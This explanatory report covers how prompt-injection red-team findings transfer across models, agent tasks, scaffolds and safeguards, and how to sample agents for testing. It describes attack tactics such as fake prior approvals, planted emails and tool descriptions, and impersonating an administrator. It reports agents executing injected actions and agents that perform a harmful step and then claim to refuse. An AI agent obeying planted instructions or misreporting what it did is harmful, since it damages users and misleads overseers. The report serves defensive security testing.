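| Mistral-7B | 25% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 45% | 25% |

The system attacked Mistral almost as well after learning on Llama, the harder model, as it did after learning on Mistral itself. Learning on Mistral helped less against Llama, but still led to almost three times the success rate of random combinations. Practice on an easy model can therefore help a team attack a harder one, even when many of the individual attacks would fail on the harder model.

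The table makes transfer look somewhat better than it is. The success rates for a system learning on the target include its early attempts, when it had learned little, while the transferred system was already trained when the count began. This probably explains why a more exploratory version succeeded on Llama 18% of the time after training on Mistral but only 16% while training on Llama. The experiment also tested two fairly old models as chatbots and used one automated judge, so it's only indirect evidence about agents.

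### Models released in the second half of 2026

Newer models resist existing attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%, according to TechFeed. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on this kind of benchmark.

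These rates can't be compared directly with older ones, because even one model's rate depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100, but on a different Gray Swan benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives failure rates for indirect attacks of 4.8% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without naming the test. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported a rate of about 2.9% for another model, GPT-6 Sol.

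The ranking has also changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the 2026 competition and failed on 45% of the rerun attacks, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on only 16%. By November, the security vendor PromptArmor was advertising its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models still do very well, but they don't lead every test. Opus 5 did better than GPT-6 Astra in ctsd's comparison, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break in a November contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

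Attackers in that contest succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against the easiest model to attack, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The highest rate was 38 times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the previous competition and about four and a half times in the 2025 one. The contests had different models and tasks, and the November rates may include attacks other than prompt injection, so the trend is uncertain. If the gap is growing, a successful attack on a weak model is becoming worse evidence that the strongest models are vulnerable.

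Low scores on these benchmarks may also exaggerate how secure the new models are. The newer Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that TechFeed describes as highly general, so it mainly measures whether ready-made attacks transfer. Developers have had time to train against similar attacks, and the organizers of the 2026 competition gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models for this purpose. *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, and describes an automated red teamer that OpenAI built to find new weaknesses. If the company with the email assistant switches to one of these models, most of its old planted emails will probably fail, and its red team will have to write new ones to find out how robust the new model is.

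## When an attack on one agent works on another with different tools or tasks

The company's email assistant and expense agent share a model but differ in almost everything else. Planted emails with instructions to forward a message can't work on the expense agent, but they may still be useful evidence about it, depending on which differences between the two agents matter.

### Copied attacks and rewritten attacks

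In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured how well one kind of attack works when the task, agent or model changes. The attack makes an agent waste time on unnecessary reasoning while still completing its task. They developed the attack for a shopping agent running on Llama 3.1 70B and reused it unchanged on other targets. For comparison, they developed new attacks for each target.

| Target | Success of the reused attack | Success of attacks developed for the target |
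|---|---|---|
| Same shopping agent, other shopping tasks | 31% | 87% |
| Email agent, same model | 29% | 86% |
| Operating-system agent, same model | 24% | 80% |
| Shopping agent on a different model | 31% | 85% |

Changing the shopping agent's task reduced the attack's success as much as changing the model did, and switching to a different agent reduced it only slightly more. Yet every target was highly vulnerable to attacks developed for it. A tester who tried only the reused attack on the operating-system agent would have measured a success rate of 24% instead of 80%.

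Attacks that people write in plain language may transfer better to agents with different tools or tasks. The researchers used the model's internal calculations to optimize the wording, which can make an attack depend heavily on one input. Their three agents also had the same basic scaffold, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing it.

An attacker who can practice on an imitation of the target is much more likely to succeed. OpenAI tried its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practice in. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's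 order.

GPT-Red achieved all three goals on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. This is only one system, and three successes don't give a success rate, but they show that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a working agent. An attacker who can build a reasonably close imitation of the expense agent may not need to practice on the original, where failed attempts could attract attention. The company's red team can also use an imitation to avoid risking real payments.

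### Attack types that work on several tasks

The AgentBeats Security Arena, a 2026 competition, kept the model fixed and varied the tasks. Each of 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The organizers ran 17,585 battles in 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The attacker could adapt after every round, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. In Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the organizers sort 1,433 winning attacks into ten types.

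Four of the ten attack types each succeeded in several scenarios. Together they accounted for 664 of the successful attacks (46%), across 14 scenarios. One of these types, citing a prior approval that never happened, worked on both an expense-approval agent and an agent that reorders industrial supplies. The other six types each succeeded mostly in one scenario.

A fake approval that fools the email assistant is well worth trying on the expense agent. But the data in Lambda's article don't fully support its title, because more than half of the wins fell outside the four widely successful types. A team that used one trick everywhere could also have raised the 46% that fell within them.

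*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the organizers' later paper, reports 3,439 wins in almost the same number of battles. The 1,433 attacks seem to be a cleaned-up selection from these, so the share could be different for the full set.

One scenario can also have several weaknesses. Three different types of attack succeeded against an agent that sorted emails, so repeating only one type, however many times, would have left the other two untested.

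One team fell and another rose by at least 13 places between the public leaderboard, which used ten known scenarios, and the unseen scenarios. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognized the scenario and chose an attack made for it, while the team that rose had given its attacker a general list of tactics to choose from. Two teams are not much evidence, but Zymet and colleagues' automated tester also remained useful on a new target when it kept what it had learned about tactics. The company's email red team should probably give its colleagues a list of tactics along with the attack texts.

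According to Lambda, about 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Lambda attributes these failures to the small changes, but some could be due to chance. When Jain and colleagues replayed the exact inputs from 62 successful battles against the same models, about a third of the replays failed. The red team should therefore try each attack on the expense agent several times and in slightly different wordings.

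### The same model on different tasks

Success rates can differ enormously between tasks even when the model, scaffold and attacker stay the same. Jain and colleagues ran the competition's basic attacker against its basic defender 50 times in each scenario:

| Defender's job | Attacker's goal | Attacker's wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Print shipping labels | Change the delivery address | 50 |
| Review expenses | Get a claim approved automatically | 37 |
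| Analyze emails | Have a phishing email rated safe | 11 |
| Answer questions about staff | Learn a confidential salary range | 0 |

The organizers had revised the scenarios to separate strong attackers and defenders from weak ones, so they are not a random sample of office tasks. But the table shows that the success rate can be low on one task and very high on another.

The easiest tasks to attack also change with the model. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 battles, but forged review scores never led it to accept a conference paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the password in only 3 battles but accepted the paper in 26. If the company switches both of its agents to a new model, the agent that was safer may no longer be.

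The scoring rule can also cause a difference between tasks. In a scenario with a compliance assistant, the researchers found no successes in 45 battles under the main rule, but 24 when they counted any appearance of the protected text in the assistant's output. In some of these, the assistant was repeating text that the attacker had supplied, which revealed nothing new.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, compared agents in 14 domains, using simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. They developed attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1, kept those that worked, and reran them on eight other agents. Their success rates are therefore transfer rates. These are some of the results for indirect attacks:

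| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro in Google ADK | GPT-5.2 in OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflow | 36% | 66% | 63% | 26% |
| Coding | 56% | 78% | 79% | 65% |
| Web browser | 5% | 62% | 25% | 28% |
| Finance | 7% | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| Legal | 27% | 56% | 66% | 65% |
| All 14 domains | 25% | 56% | 47% | 36% |

Claude's overall rate of 25% would be a bad prediction of its rate in coding (56%) or browsing (5%). Its rate was five times as high in office workflow as in finance, while Gemini's rates in those two domains were almost equal.

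Chen and colleagues observe that communication services such as Gmail were generally easier to attack through than financial services such as PayPal. But in the Security Arena, the expense reviewer lost more than three times as often as the email analyst, so the company shouldn't assume that its expense agent is safer just because it handles money.

An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. Attacks on the Gemini agent worked 27% of the time when they were in the agent's environment, such as in an email, and 63% of the time when they were in a tool's description. The overall rate of 56% therefore probably overstates the risk from a stranger who can only send emails.

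Agents were most vulnerable to attacks in which each step looked like ordinary work, such as sending customer data to the wrong person. They were better at refusing to produce openly prohibited content. Leaking a message and making a wrongful payment can both look like ordinary work, so the model's record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of how either of the company's agents would handle such attacks.

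Some agents resist attacks only because they carry out tasks poorly. The open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 4% of ordinary customer-management tasks, and 9% of the attacks in that domain succeeded. The attack success rate for such an agent may rise if the company deploying it gives it better tools or a more capable model.

Developers' tests of their own models show similar variation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks on tasks such as web browsing and email, but left out coding agents to see whether the resistance would carry over. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on held-out attacks and tasks, which included coding. In a repeat of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on, GPT-Red succeeded against the same model less than 4% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the held-out sets included attacks that OpenAI had selected for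 their strength.

### The same model in different scaffolds

In the Security Arena, every team's defender used the same model. Jain and colleagues left out two defenders that often crashed and measured attack success rates from 8.5% to 32.2% against the rest, so the scaffold alone can change the rate almost fourfold.

The choice of defender had less effect on which scenarios were weakest. The researchers ranked the scenarios by attack success against the basic defender and compared that ranking with one based on the average for the other 20. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. But averaging hides differences between individual defenders. The paper's measure of agreement among all 21 implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between any two. If an attack on expense approval works well in one scaffold, the task is probably a weak point in another scaffold too,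 but the success rate could be very different.

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two scaffolds, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw. Indirect attacks succeeded 47% of the time in the Agents SDK and 36% in OpenClaw, and direct attacks succeeded 59% and 39% of the time. The agent completed about 80% of ordinary tasks in both scaffolds. They conclude that better scaffolds can make agents much safer with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

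The comparison may exaggerate OpenClaw's advantage, because the attacks were apparently developed against an agent in the Agents SDK. The difference also varied greatly by domain. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 26% of the time instead of 63% in office workflow, but 65% instead of 66% in legal work. An owner therefore can't estimate the rate for one scaffold by applying a standard discount to the rate for another.

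Agents in OpenAI's and Google's scaffolds often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because these scaffolds run several tool calls in a batch, while Claude Code and OpenClaw run them one at a time. If the expense agent approves a false claim and then writes that it can't approve it, a tester who reads only the final answer will miss the successful attack.

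Scaffolds also differ in whether they give the agent memory. Jain and colleagues let an attacker try repeatedly against defenders that either kept the conversation in memory or started afresh each time. Memory reduced the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 battles to 17. Most of this drop came from one task, extracting action items from meeting notes, where wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. On the other two tasks combined, wins fell only from 18 of 36 to 16.

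Whether the expense agent remembers earlier claims could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all. Memory could also help an attacker if text planted in one claim influences the agent's decision on the next.

### Changed instructions and safeguards

A small change to an agent's instructions can stop one kind of attack but not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main part of its input. Across six scenarios and three models, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. They fell from 23 of 90 to zero in the two scenarios that involved fake authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the scenario with the previous user's password.

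The attacker had up to 15 rounds to find a way around the new paragraph, which makes the zeros more convincing than if the researchers had only rerun old attacks. But the paragraph wouldn't suit every agent. People often send an email to correct an earlier one, so an assistant that always trusts the earlier message will make mistakes. The expense agent could use a similar rule more easily, because a receipt should never override the company's policy.

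Safeguards outside the model can have an even larger effect. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, attacked agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. On its Slack tasks, their method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method. They then added a monitor that compares the agent's actions with those seen in earlier attacks and can intervene. The monitor reduced the success rate of every attack method they tested to nearly zero, and the agents could still do their ordinary work.

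The monitor was trained on attacks found with the researchers' own method, so an attacker who adapts to it might succeed more often. But if the expense agent had a monitor like this and the email assistant didn't, the attack's success rate against the assistant would be almost useless for predicting its success rate against the expense agent.

### Is it enough to test the model?

Testing every complete agent takes a lot of work, and some researchers think that tests of the underlying model can replace much of it. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They point out that a model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send it everything it needs each time. A tester can therefore save the model's input at the step where the agent reads the planted text, and test that step without building the rest of the agent.

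The researchers created ten such situations, each with three levels of defense. In one, a legal assistant reads a court filing with planted instructions. In an online game, 947 people wrote more than 194,000 different attacks, and the researchers used 210 of the best to test 34 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure at every level of defense.

Bazinska and colleagues also replaced the ten situations with new ones and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. This is encouraging for a company choosing a model before building an agent, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers note that about 3% of random rankings would match the original at least as well, which suggests that they compared only about seven models.

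Bazinska and colleagues' results also show why testing the model isn't enough to predict an agent's success rate. The ranking of models changed with the type of task, so the best model for one agent may not be the best for another. The three levels of defense were basic instructions, stronger instructions, and a check by the same model, with no separate filters or limits on permissions. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that the model is only one component of an agent's security, and that their method can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a planted document.

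Other researchers have found failures that appear only in the complete agent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares attacks on gpt-oss-20b by itself with attacks on an agent that uses it. Attacks on the agent achieved some harmful goals that attacks on the model alone could not. Attacks from one setting had mixed success in the other.

One explanation, from the OpenClaw study *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), is that an agent acts on everything in its context, including the user's request and the steps it has already taken. An attacker can therefore redirect the agent without changing the request.

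The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The saved input in Bazinska and colleagues' method includes the agent's earlier steps and the material it has read, so it can capture failures that depend on context if the tester picks the right step. But it can't show that an agent acts before refusing, never opens the planted document, or lacks permission to make a payment. Testing single steps is an easy way to choose a model and look for weaknesses, but measuring how often attacks succeed against a deployment requires testing that deployment.

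Model developers have begun to use both approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes prompt injection scenarios that cover coding, computer use and tool use. It also announces that Beam will take part in a three-week bug bounty, which tests models inside the scaffolds companies use in their products.

### From the email assistant to the expense agent

The company can compare its two deployments on each of the seven parts and consider how each difference affects the findings on the email assistant.

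| Part | What to expect on the expense agent | Quick rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tendency to obey instructions in data should carry over | Save the model's input when it reads a receipt, add a rewritten attack, and run that step 30 times |
| Instructions | Attacks with a fake approval might work, depending on how the policy treats exceptions | Submit a claim that breaks policy and mentions an invented approval |
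| Scaffold | Attacks spread over several messages might work if the agent remembers earlier claims | Submit related claims in one queue, then in separate sessions |
| Tools | Attacks that forward messages can't work, but the same tactic might cause a wrongful approval | Keep the tactic and change the goal |
| Permissions | The damage will be different, because the agent can see all employees' claims and approve payments | Check which claims and payments a successful attack can reach |
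| Data sources | Attacks by strangers might work if supplier invoices reach the agent | Send a harmless marked invoice through the normal process and see what text arrives |
| Safeguards | Attacks that the mail filter blocked might work, because the expense agent has no such filter | Rewrite the blocked attacks as well as the successful ones |

Red teams could easily leave out the attacks in the last row, which fooled the model but which the filter caught. If the report on the email agent lists only successful attacks, the company won't have these, and some of them may be the most dangerous attacks on the expense agent.

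The single-step test is a good first test because it costs little to run and can't trigger a real payment. If a rewritten attack works at least 10% of the time, 30 independent attempts have at least about a 96% chance of producing a success. The red team can then try the successful attacks on a full copy of the expense agent that is disconnected from real payments. The full copy needs testing even if every single-step attempt fails, because some weaknesses appear only in the complete agent.

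If an attack works in the single step but not in the full copy, something around the model is probably stopping it. The team can find out what by changing one part of the copy at a time. If the attack fails in both tests, the team may have rewritten it badly. Testers should then revise it based on the agent's responses. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, automated attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without this information won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

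Suppose a rewritten attack works in 9 of 30 single-step runs but never in the full copy, and the team finds that the receipt reader drops the small print containing the attack. The new agent has the same weakness as the email assistant, and only the receipt reader keeps attackers from using it. The company should record this, because whoever replaces the receipt reader will probably not think of it as a security measure.

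## Choosing which deployments to test

Suppose the company now has 200 agents, including the email assistant and the expense agent, and its red team can test only some of them. How the team chooses them determines what it can learn about the rest. With a random sample, it can estimate how many of the 200 are flawed. Testing the agents that look most dangerous will probably uncover more flaws but doesn't allow such an estimate.

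### Listing and grouping the agents

The company first needs a complete list of its agents, because a sample is evidence only about the agents it was drawn from. If employees have built 30 unregistered agents, even a perfect test of all 200 registered ones would miss those 30, which may well be worse protected. Billing records for model use are one place to look for unregistered agents.

The company also has to decide what counts as one deployment. If 500 employees use the email assistant, each with their own mailbox, it makes sense to count the assistant once, as long as everything else is the same. Counting each user separately would give a list of 699 entries, and a random sample would be mostly email assistants. But if the sales department's version can also search the customer database, that version should have its own entry.

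Next, the company can group the agents by the parts they share. Suppose it builds them from 20 templates, with ten agents per template. Each template fixes the model, scaffold and safeguards, and each department adds its own instructions, tools, permissions and data sources. Agents from the same template will probably share some weaknesses, although different tasks or tools can greatly change how often an attack succeeds.

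The company also needs to group its agents by possible harm, which depends mainly on what an agent can do without a person's approval and on who can write text that it reads. An agent that pays suppliers and reads email from strangers belongs in the top group, and one that answers employees' questions about the canteen menu belongs in the bottom group. The company can assign these groups from its records of permissions and data sources, so they are more reliable than a guess about which agents are easy to fool.

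If 12 agents are in the top group, the company should test all 12, because a missed flaw in one of them could cost far more than the test. It can then sample from the other 188. The calculations are simpler for a random sample of all 200, though, so it helps to start with that case.

### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose ten of the 200 agents have a serious flaw and a test always finds it. The chance that the first agent drawn is sound is 190/200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are sound, so the chance that the second is sound too is 189/199. Multiplying these fractions for a sample of n agents gives the chance of missing all ten flawed ones. This is a case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

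P(miss all) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of agents, D is the number of flawed ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 200 and D = 10, a sample of 50 misses every flawed agent 5.2% of the time, and a sample of 51 misses them all 4.9% of the time. So the company has to test 51 agents for a 95% chance of including at least one flawed agent.

The company doesn't know in advance how many agents are flawed, and the required sample depends heavily on that number:

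| Flawed agents among the 200 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 1 | 190 |

So the company has to decide how many flawed agents would be too many to miss. If even one could do unacceptable damage, sampling saves almost no testing.

Some auditors instead test the square root of the number of items, rounded up. For 200 agents that is 15, and a random sample of 15 misses all ten flawed agents about 45% of the time. The rule also works less well for small organizations than for large ones. If 5% of agents are flawed, an organization with 1,700 agents would test 42 and miss every flawed one about 11% of the time. An organization with 20 agents would test five and miss its single flawed agent 75% of the time.

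Even the sample of 51 will leave most of the flawed agents untested, since it contains an average of 2.55 of the ten. For a 95% chance of including all ten, the company would have to test 199 agents. A random sample is therefore a good way to learn whether there is a problem, but the company has to find the remaining flawed agents by other means, such as checking every agent that shares a part with one that failed.

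### When tests miss flaws

Real tests often miss flaws. If a test of a flawed agent finds the flaw with probability d, each flawed agent has a chance of about d × n/200 of being both drawn and caught. The chance of finding nothing is then roughly:

(1 − d × n/200)^10

This is slightly too high because the draws aren't independent. The exact figures, which average over the number of flawed agents in the sample, are:

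| Agents tested | Chance of finding no flawed agent if d = 1 | If d = 0.5 | If d = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45% | 68% | 82% |
| 51 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 103 | 0.06% | 5% | 24% |
| 200 | 0% | 0.1% | 5% |

If tests catch only half of the flawed agents in the sample, the required sample roughly doubles, from 51 to 103. If they catch 26%, testing all 200 agents gives barely a 95% chance of finding a flawed one. The 26% is an illustrative figure from the ten student teams that attacked the fictional bank, who found about 26% of the known flaws on average. The rate for an AI agent could be much higher or lower.

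With a fixed budget, the company has to choose between testing many agents briefly and testing a few thoroughly. Suppose it can pay for 100 days of testing, and each day spent on a flawed agent has a 26% chance of revealing the flaw. If the team tests 100 agents for one day each, it will find nothing about 25% of the time. If it tests 50 agents for two days each, it will find nothing about 30% of the time, because some of the second days are spent on agents whose flaw the team has already found. The difference is small, and testing fewer agents for longer would be better if the team needed most of the first day just to learn how an agent works.

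All these figures depend on the tests succeeding or failing independently, which is doubtful if the ten agents have the same flaw and the same team tests them all. In the extreme case, the team either knows an attack that works on all ten or knows none that works on any. Its chance of finding the flaw is then at most 26%, even if it tests all 200 agents.

An automated set of attacks is especially likely to have this problem, since it misses the same things on every agent. It is still worth running on all of them if it is cheap. People with different methods can then test a sample of the agents, including some that passed the automated test.

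### Agents built from the same template

A red team that picks a few templates at random and tests every agent built from them has to learn only a few scaffolds, but ten agents from one template may all give much the same result.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents tested from each template, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two agents from the same template. If ρ is 0, sharing a template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, the agents from a template are either all flawed or all sound. Suppose 20% of all agents are flawed and ρ is 0.5. If one agent from a template is found to be flawed, each of the others has a 60% chance of being flawed too.

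The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would differ between samples. If each result has variance v, the average of m independent results has variance v/m. When the results are correlated, each one tends to vary with the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the company tests 50 agents, ten from each of five templates, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 50 results carry about as much information as nine independent ones (50/5.5). If the team finds that 20% of the agents are flawed, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points instead of the 11 points it would be with 50 independent results.

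No published measurement of ρ for a company's agents seems to exist, so 0.5 is only an example. ρ probably varies with the type of flaw. A weakness in the shared mail filter could affect every agent from a template, while a badly written expense policy affects only one. The company can estimate ρ from its own results only if it tests at least two agents from each of many templates.

Clustering doesn't change the calculation for a simple random sample. A random sample of 51 misses all ten flawed agents 4.9% of the time, whether they come from one template or ten. It matters a great deal for other ways of choosing, as a comparison of four plans shows (again with perfect tests):

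| Plan | Chance of missing all ten if they share one template | Chance of missing all ten if they come from ten different templates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents at random | 5% | 5% |
| All ten agents from each of five random templates | 75% | 2% |
| One random agent from each template, 20 in total | 0% | 35% |
| Two or three random agents from each template, 50 in total | 0% | 6% |

Testing whole templates is the best plan if the flaws are scattered and by far the worst if they are concentrated. The company won't know which is true before it tests. Testing two or three agents from every template works well either way, but it requires learning how all 20 templates work.

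### Random, stratified and worst-case samples

Stratified sampling means choosing some agents at random from every group, as in the last plan. Agents can be grouped by template, level of harm or both. Worst-case sampling means testing the agents that seem most likely to fail or to cause serious harm.

| Way of choosing | What the results support | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An estimate of how many of the 200 agents are flawed, with a margin of error | A sample of 51 includes only about three of the 12 most dangerous agents |
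| Stratified | The same estimate, usually more precise, and separate estimates for groups with enough tests | The company has to weight the results by group size |
| Worst-case | Claims about the agents tested | No estimate for the other agents |

A worst-case sample will find problems sooner if the company is good at recognizing weak agents. Suppose any flawed agent is three times as likely to be picked at each draw as any sound one. Fifteen tests will then miss all ten flawed agents about 10% of the time, instead of 45%. But if the company's judgment is so bad that flawed agents are only a third as likely to be picked, the chance of missing them all rises to about 76%.

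A company that tests the agents it expects to be weakest may choose the wrong ones, because the tasks that are easiest to attack change with the model, and an agent that handles money isn't necessarily better protected than one that handles email. The company also can't use a sample chosen this way to estimate how many of its agents are flawed. If 6 of the 15 selected agents are flawed, 40% of all its agents could be, or those six could be the only ones. To tell which, the company would need to know how much more likely its method was to pick flawed agents than sound ones.

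The best plan for most organizations is probably to test every agent in the top group and a random selection of the others. With 51 tests, the company could test its 12 most dangerous agents and 39 of the other 188. This makes the check on the other 188 somewhat weaker. If all ten flawed agents are among them, a random 39 will miss all ten about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for a random sample of 51 from the full list. Spreading the 39 tests over all the templates would reduce the risk of missing a flaw shared by every agent built from the same template.

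The company has to be careful when it combines the results. Suppose 4 of the 12 dangerous agents and 2 of the other 39 are flawed. Adding these together gives 6 out of 51, or 12%, which would mean about 24 flawed agents in total. That is too high, because the company tested all of the dangerous agents but only about a fifth of the others. The correct estimate takes the 4 as they are and scales up the 2:

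4 + 188 × 2/39 = about 14 flawed agents, or 7%

This estimate is still rough. With two flawed agents in a random sample of 39, a 95% interval for the other 188 runs from 2 to about 30 flawed agents. If the tests missed some flaws, the true number could be even higher. The company can reasonably report that its problem isn't limited to the dangerous agents, but it shouldn't treat the 7% as precise.

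Whoever draws the random part of the sample should use a random number generator and record the draw. If department heads can suggest which of their agents to test, they may offer the ones they are proud of. Replacing an agent because it is hard to set up for testing causes a similar bias, since complicated agents may have more flaws.

### Sampling in payment card security

Auditors in other fields have also had to decide when testing a sample is enough. Businesses that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which lets an assessor check some of a company's systems instead of all of them. The standard sets no fixed sample size, but the sample must include every variant in use, such as each operating system version and each server function. It must also be larger if controls differ between systems than if the company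 applies the same ones everywhere.

An assessor who relied on standardized controls and then finds that they don't work has to consider a larger sample. The assessor picks a different sample each time, without influence from the company, so that the same systems don't go untested year after year. Sampling is optional, as the council explains in *Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.x?*, but an assessor who doesn't sample has to test everything. PCI DSS encourages testing everything when automation makes that quick.

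These rules are good practice for AI agents too, but they allow sampling only by the assessor, who checks whether the company has met the requirements. The company itself must meet them on all its systems. For example, its quarterly vulnerability scans have to cover every system. Red teaming an agent is closer to such a scan than to an assessor's check, so the standard gives little support for a company testing only 51 of its 200 agents.

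The requirement to include every variant is also hard to meet. Servers come in a limited number of types, but if each of the 200 agents has its own combination of instructions, tools and data sources, the company would have to test all 200. It could count only the 20 templates as variants, but that assumes that what the departments add doesn't affect security, an assumption that is often false.

Sampling works much better for controls that are either present or absent. The wording of an attack doesn't affect whether the mail filter is on or the payment system enforces the $500 limit. If one central system applies these settings to all agents, checking a few agents from each template provides good evidence about the others.

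### The square-root rule for multi-site audits

The square-root rule appears in the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023). It applies when a certification body audits an organization whose many sites, such as a bank's branches, all follow one management system. The forum closed at the start of 2026, according to its archived page *IAF Documents*, but the rule is still in use. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, lists a replacement document from the forum's successor with no substantive changes to the text.

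The minimum sample for a first audit is the square root of the number of sites. For the yearly audits that follow, it is 0.6 times the square root, or nine sites out of 200. Auditors have to test more sites if the work is complex or risky, or if practices differ between sites. At least a quarter of the sample has to be random, and the auditors choose the rest to be as different from one another as possible.

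So only four of the 15 agents would have to be chosen at random. A random sample of four would include none of the ten flawed agents about 81% of the time, so the result would depend mostly on how well the auditors chose the other 11. The 45% calculated earlier applies only if all 15 are chosen at random.

The rule makes more sense for its original purpose, which is to check whether a management system works across an organization. Besides visiting sites, at least once a year the auditors also audit the central office that runs the system. That office must include every site in its internal audits and have the power to order corrections at any of them. The document also takes cost into account, since it aims for an audit that is practical and gives adequate confidence. It sets no target for the chance of missing a bad site.

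An attacker needs only one flawed agent, even if the company's agents are well managed on average. The rule also allows sampling only where sites do very similar work. Ten branches that open accounts in the same way may qualify, but ten agents with different tools and data probably don't, even if they come from one template. Where sites are too different to sample, the document requires an initial audit of every site and then audits of 30% of them each year.

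A company could reasonably use the square-root rule to check how it manages its agents, such as whether someone approves each new tool and logs what the agents do. For testing resistance to attack, the rule's requirements for handling faults are more useful than its sample size. When auditors find a fault at one site, the organization has to investigate whether other sites have it too, and auditors increase their sampling until they are satisfied. A major fault at any site blocks certification for all sites, and the organization can't avoid this by dropping the faulty one.

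If the red team finds a serious flaw in one agent, the company should likewise look for it in the other nine from the same template, and in any other agent that shares the part responsible. Just as auditors always audit the central office, the red team should examine shared parts, such as the mail filter, directly in every round instead of relying on the sample to include them.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

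The EU's rules for advanced AI models allow a different shortcut, in which a developer tests one model fully and does less for others it can show are no riskier. Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models.

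If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. Developers normally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this for a model that is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk they have identified. Such a model may also not need independent outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring them unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts.

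*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison is based on benchmark results and similarities in features such as architecture. Developers usually have that much information only about their own models.

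This reasoning is strongest for dangers that grow with a model's abilities. If the largest model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, a smaller model with lower scores probably can't either. The reasoning fails for prompt injection, because a less capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. So a company that red teams an agent running on Opus can't assume the same agent running on Haiku would be at least as resistant.

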